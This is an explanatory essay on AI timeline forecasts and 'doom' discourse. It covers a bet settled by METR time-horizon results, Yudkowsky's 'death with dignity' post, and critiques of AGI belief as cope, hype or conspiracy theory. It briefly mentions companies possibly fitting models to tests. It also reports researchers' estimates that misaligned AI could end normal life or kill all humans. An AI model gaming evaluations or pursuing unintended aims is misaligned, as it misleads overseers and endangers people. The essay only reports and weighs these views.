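Cole Wyeth, who researches mathematical theories of ideal agents, was sceptical of short timelines. In 2025 he suspected that much of language models' recent progress was illusory, partly because companies might be fitting their models to the tests. He expected METR's measurements to show this, and made a public bet with Kokotajlo. According to a comment in the online discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, Wyeth's main claim in the bet was that time horizons would "plateau before 8 hours".

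That discussion was about how much weight to give the five-hour result for Opus 4.5. One argument was that METR's figure was an outlier, and that other benchmarks suggested a smaller jump, with overall progress perhaps a month ahead of expectations. Wyeth had thought for a couple of months that he would lose, but the later 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 still surprised him. He conceded, and Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. Wyeth congratulated Kokotajlo on being right and added that they had both hoped Kokotajlo would be wrong.

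Wyeth now considered very short timelines more likely than not, but still gave much later dates a substantial probability. He said the bet was not the main reason. He also began looking for research that would produce results sooner and for jobs that would give him more influence in the near future.

The result that settled the bet was uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its lower end was still on Wyeth's side of the line. Cotra explains that the test had few very long tasks, that researchers had often guessed how long those would take a person, and that the model had nearly reached the top of what the test could measure. Even so, a plateau below eight hours looks very unlikely in hindsight. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most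 relevant to AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

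## "Doom-pilled", and the comparison with conspiracy theories

Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may expect it to cure cancer or to kill everyone. "Doom-pilled" is the obvious word for a person who expects the latter, but in talk about AI, examples with known dates are hard to find for "doom-pilled", "doompilled" and "black-pilled", and easier to find for "doomer". None of the three "-pilled" terms seems to have a settled definition.

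The closest dated term to "doom-pilled" comes from a 2026 podcast interview with Liron Shapira, which includes a segment on how he got "Yudkowsky-Pilled". Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in 2000 and has spent most of the time since then warning that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Shapira puts his "p(doom)", the probability of such a catastrophe, at 50%. One of the numbers Yudkowsky gives, according to MIT Technology Review, is 99.5%. To move from 50% to 99.5%, or from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 199 to 1, Shapira would need evidence about 200 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. He is Yudkowsky-pilled in that he accepts the argument, though he is much less sure of the conclusion.

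### Likely, unavoidable or hopeless

Words like "doom-pilled" run together three things: thinking that catastrophe is likely, thinking that it is unavoidable, and giving up.

Some of the people who give alarming estimates don't think catastrophe is more likely than not. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two of them. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers didn't intend) would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or something like a major war. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Both expect to survive, but the risks they describe are far higher than people would accept on a flight.

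Others think catastrophe is likely but avoidable. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told MIT Technology Review that "we are definitely on track" to build AI that kills everybody, and that people should stop immediately, which assumes that stopping would work. *Open letter to doomers* goes further and calls alignment, the task of making AI reliably do what people want, "literally and completely" impossible. Its author is still campaigning because people can avoid the danger by not building the AI.

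*Have we already lost?* (2026) makes the distinction most clearly. It asks whether AI safety researchers have passed the point after which doom is "both likely and effectively outside of our control", and answers no, although its author had become more pessimistic since 2024, partly because AI companies' voluntary safety commitments seemed unlikely to hold.

People may slide from one of these attitudes to the next. LeCun and another AI researcher, François Chollet, warned of this in The Decoder's article *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. They thought forecasts of doom were convincing some people that catastrophe was inevitable, and that those people could become depressed and anxious instead of looking for solutions.

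### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. This is his best-known expression of despair. It sounds like the fatalism of the black pill, and it is a good test of whether someone can hold one of the three attitudes without the others.

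However, he defined dignity in a way that rewards work, measuring it in humanity's log odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. Going from 0.1% to an even chance would take about ten bits. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits would mean survival, though he told readers not to get their hopes up.

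The unit makes hopeless work look more worthwhile, because one bit adds 17 percentage points to the chance of survival when the odds are even but only a tenth of a point when the chance is 0.1%. Someone who cared only about the chance of survival would try hardest near even odds. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried that hard when survival seemed about 50% likely, and had partly burned himself out. He was now taking some time off and trying "a little less hard".

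He also warned against acting as though a long-shot plan will work just because everyone dies otherwise. People who allow themselves one comforting assumption tend to make more. Three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, would leave them planning for a world that has a 0.1% chance of being real. He rejected lying to keep people cheerful, too.

Yudkowsky thought catastrophe almost certain but told people to keep working. One reader replied that aiming for dignity was, on an emotional level, "tantamount to giving up". Another wrote that the post had helped finally convince them to try to solve alignment themselves. LeCun and Chollet's worry therefore applies to some readers but not others.

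The post ends with a choice much like the one Morpheus offers Neo. An imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and adds that only the reader can decide "whether to live in one mental world or the other". When the reader asks how to decide, Yudkowsky says to work out what is true, which Neo had no way to do before he swallowed the pill.

### A secret most people have heard

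The danger is discussed openly rather than hidden. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of US adults were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (cited in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, Our World in Data, 2026). In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky has published papers on the danger since at least 2008.

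Many people did learn of the experts' odds suddenly, though. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that September, after millions discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction. It began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning. Researchers had been discussing the risk in public for years, but his readers may have felt they were being let in on a secret.

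Wennerberg's impression, contrary to the poll, is that very few outsiders take the doomers seriously. When he asked about them at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, the audience laughed. That audience was not representative of the public, since Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products. But "somewhat concerned" is also a weak answer, which someone could give if they put the risk at 1% and rarely thought about it.

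### Cope and hype

If nearly everyone has heard the claim, believers need another explanation for why so many reject it. On 24 June 2026 roon wrote that being "agi pilled" is unpleasant and that most intelligent people cannot stomach it. On this view, sceptics' disbelief is what internet slang calls "cope", a comforting belief that protects people from a painful truth. Eleven days earlier roon had described "AGI-pilled" as a compliment for people who reason well about the future. Together, the posts imply that believers are better able than other intelligent people to accept an unpleasant conclusion.

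This is probably true of some sceptics. A programmer with a mortgage has good reason not to want AI to replace programmers, and that may bias how they read the evidence. But that bias doesn't make the belief any more likely to be true.

Suppose 80% of intelligent people would reject the belief that AGI is near if it were far off. If AGI were near, the evidence would persuade more of them, but some would be unable to face it, so perhaps 60% would still reject the belief. Someone who starts at even odds and then meets an intelligent sceptic should multiply those odds by 60/80, which gives 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the fear were so strong that 80% would reject the belief either way, meeting the sceptic should change nothing. Cope can therefore make disagreement worthless as evidence against the belief. Disagreement would support the belief only if intelligent people rejected it more often when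 it was true than when it was false.

Sceptics also use psychology to explain why people believe in the danger. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, explained Coxon's warning by saying that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". Hamiel also set out to answer Coxon's statements directly, and only those answers could show that Coxon was wrong. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* more gently suggests that intelligent people believe in the danger through a mixture of foreboding and motivated reasoning. It cites the psychologist Tali Sharot's finding that people tend to be hopeful about their own lives and gloomy about society. This explanation, that gloom about the future draws people to the belief, differs from roon's, that people avoid the belief because it is frightening. Both could be true of different people.

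Another common explanation is self-interest. The subtitle of Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the threat a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", and Lennard's (2026) *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* makes a similar complaint about executives who are getting very rich. There is good reason to discount a warning from someone who profits by sounding powerful. But self-interest doesn't fit Coxon well, who quit, or researchers who held the view long before there was much money in it. Goedecke replies that they "truly do believe" it, which means they aren't lying, but they could still be wrong.

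### AGI as a conspiracy theory

The most developed argument of this kind comes from Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review. He had reported on AI for more than a decade, and he says that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy theory and that the field's results are often jaw-dropping. He also jokingly invites readers down "this rabbit hole". His case rests on four resemblances:

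- **A vague object.** Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI and later co-founded DeepMind, said he hadn't had an especially clear definition in mind. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* gives a precise one from a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, but the test there is whether a system could make $100 billion in profit.
- **Moving dates.** When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in 2025, believers pushed their predictions back and went on believing. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking, once researched a group in Arizona whose members thought they were immortal. When one of them died, the others concluded that the dead person must have done something wrong.
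- **A hidden truth.** Insiders talk as if they know something that Heaven doesn't, but nobody has ever been able to tell him what it is.
- **Salvation or ruin.** The same chief executives who promise abundance and trips to the stars have signed a warning about extinction.

Ilya Sutskever reportedly led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, and people don't weigh evidence while they are chanting.

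The strongest version of the argument is that believers have made their belief impossible to disprove. If no one can say what AGI is, no one can show that it has failed to arrive, and when a deadline passes, believers just set a later one. When Heaven suggested to Krueger that this sounded like an article of faith, Krueger called the idea "completely backwards" and said that sceptics who deny the obvious are the ones relying on faith.

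Neither accusation shows who is right, because the four resemblances are about how people hold the belief, and people can hold a true belief badly. If engineers had chanted in 1965 that people would land on the moon, they would still have been right.

Much of what AGI believers expected has also turned out to be testable. In October 2025, Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology, told Heaven that "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI is around the corner. That same month, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. The projects cover only work that people can do remotely, and the model still fell short on most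 of them. But anyone who thought in 2025 that AI's progress was mostly talk should have expected a much lower score.

The complaint about moving dates is fairly weak, because a forecaster who sees a disappointing model should move the date later. Many forecasters moved theirs earlier again in 2026 when progress sped up, whereas the immortals in Arizona never adjusted anything. A date that always stays the same distance away is more suspicious. One senior AI executive told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year off, because otherwise companies couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm. That is a good reason to ignore dates in recruitment pitches, but it is not much evidence against a forecaster who publishes a probability for each year.

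Heaven's point about vagueness holds up better. No one can tell from a score of 41.3% when to announce AGI, and executives have announced it without a test.

Predictions of doom are harder to test than predictions of progress. Suppose someone is evenly split between Shlegeris's 20% chance of disaster within a year and a sceptic's 0%. If the year passes normally, Shlegeris will have given that outcome an 80% chance and the sceptic 100%. The odds on Shlegeris's view move from 1:1 to 4:5, so confidence in it falls only from 50% to 44%. If he repeated the forecast every year, five quiet years would bring that confidence down to about 25%. A disaster would settle the question much faster, but too late for the answer to be much use. Still, each quiet year counts slightly against his forecast, whereas the believers in Arizona had ruled out any evidence against their own belief.

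### Pressure in both directions

One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk, wrote that even long conversations rarely pull anyone out of the "AGI IS COMING attractor state", meaning a state a group keeps falling back into. The commenter didn't think anyone intended this. In the commenter's account, people who expect to die in two years find it hard to stay calm, and in a close-knit community they make each other more afraid.

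Another commenter remembered pressure the other way. In 2016 they gave the scaling hypothesis about a 20% chance, and felt "a lot of social pressure from academic peers" against even that much. They thought this had probably delayed their move into full-time work on AI safety. When DeepMind started in 2010, Legg and his co-founders met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". By 2025 Ben Goertzel, who put the term AGI on the cover of a book in 2007, complained that working on AGI had become almost "what your grandma tells you to do to get a job".

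These are anecdotes, some recalled many years later, and people who write on LessWrong are not typical even of AI researchers. These accounts can't show which pressure is stronger or how many people have changed their minds because of it. Which pressure people feel seems to depend on who they spend time with, and a researcher who left a university department in 2016 for an AI safety group could have felt both kinds.
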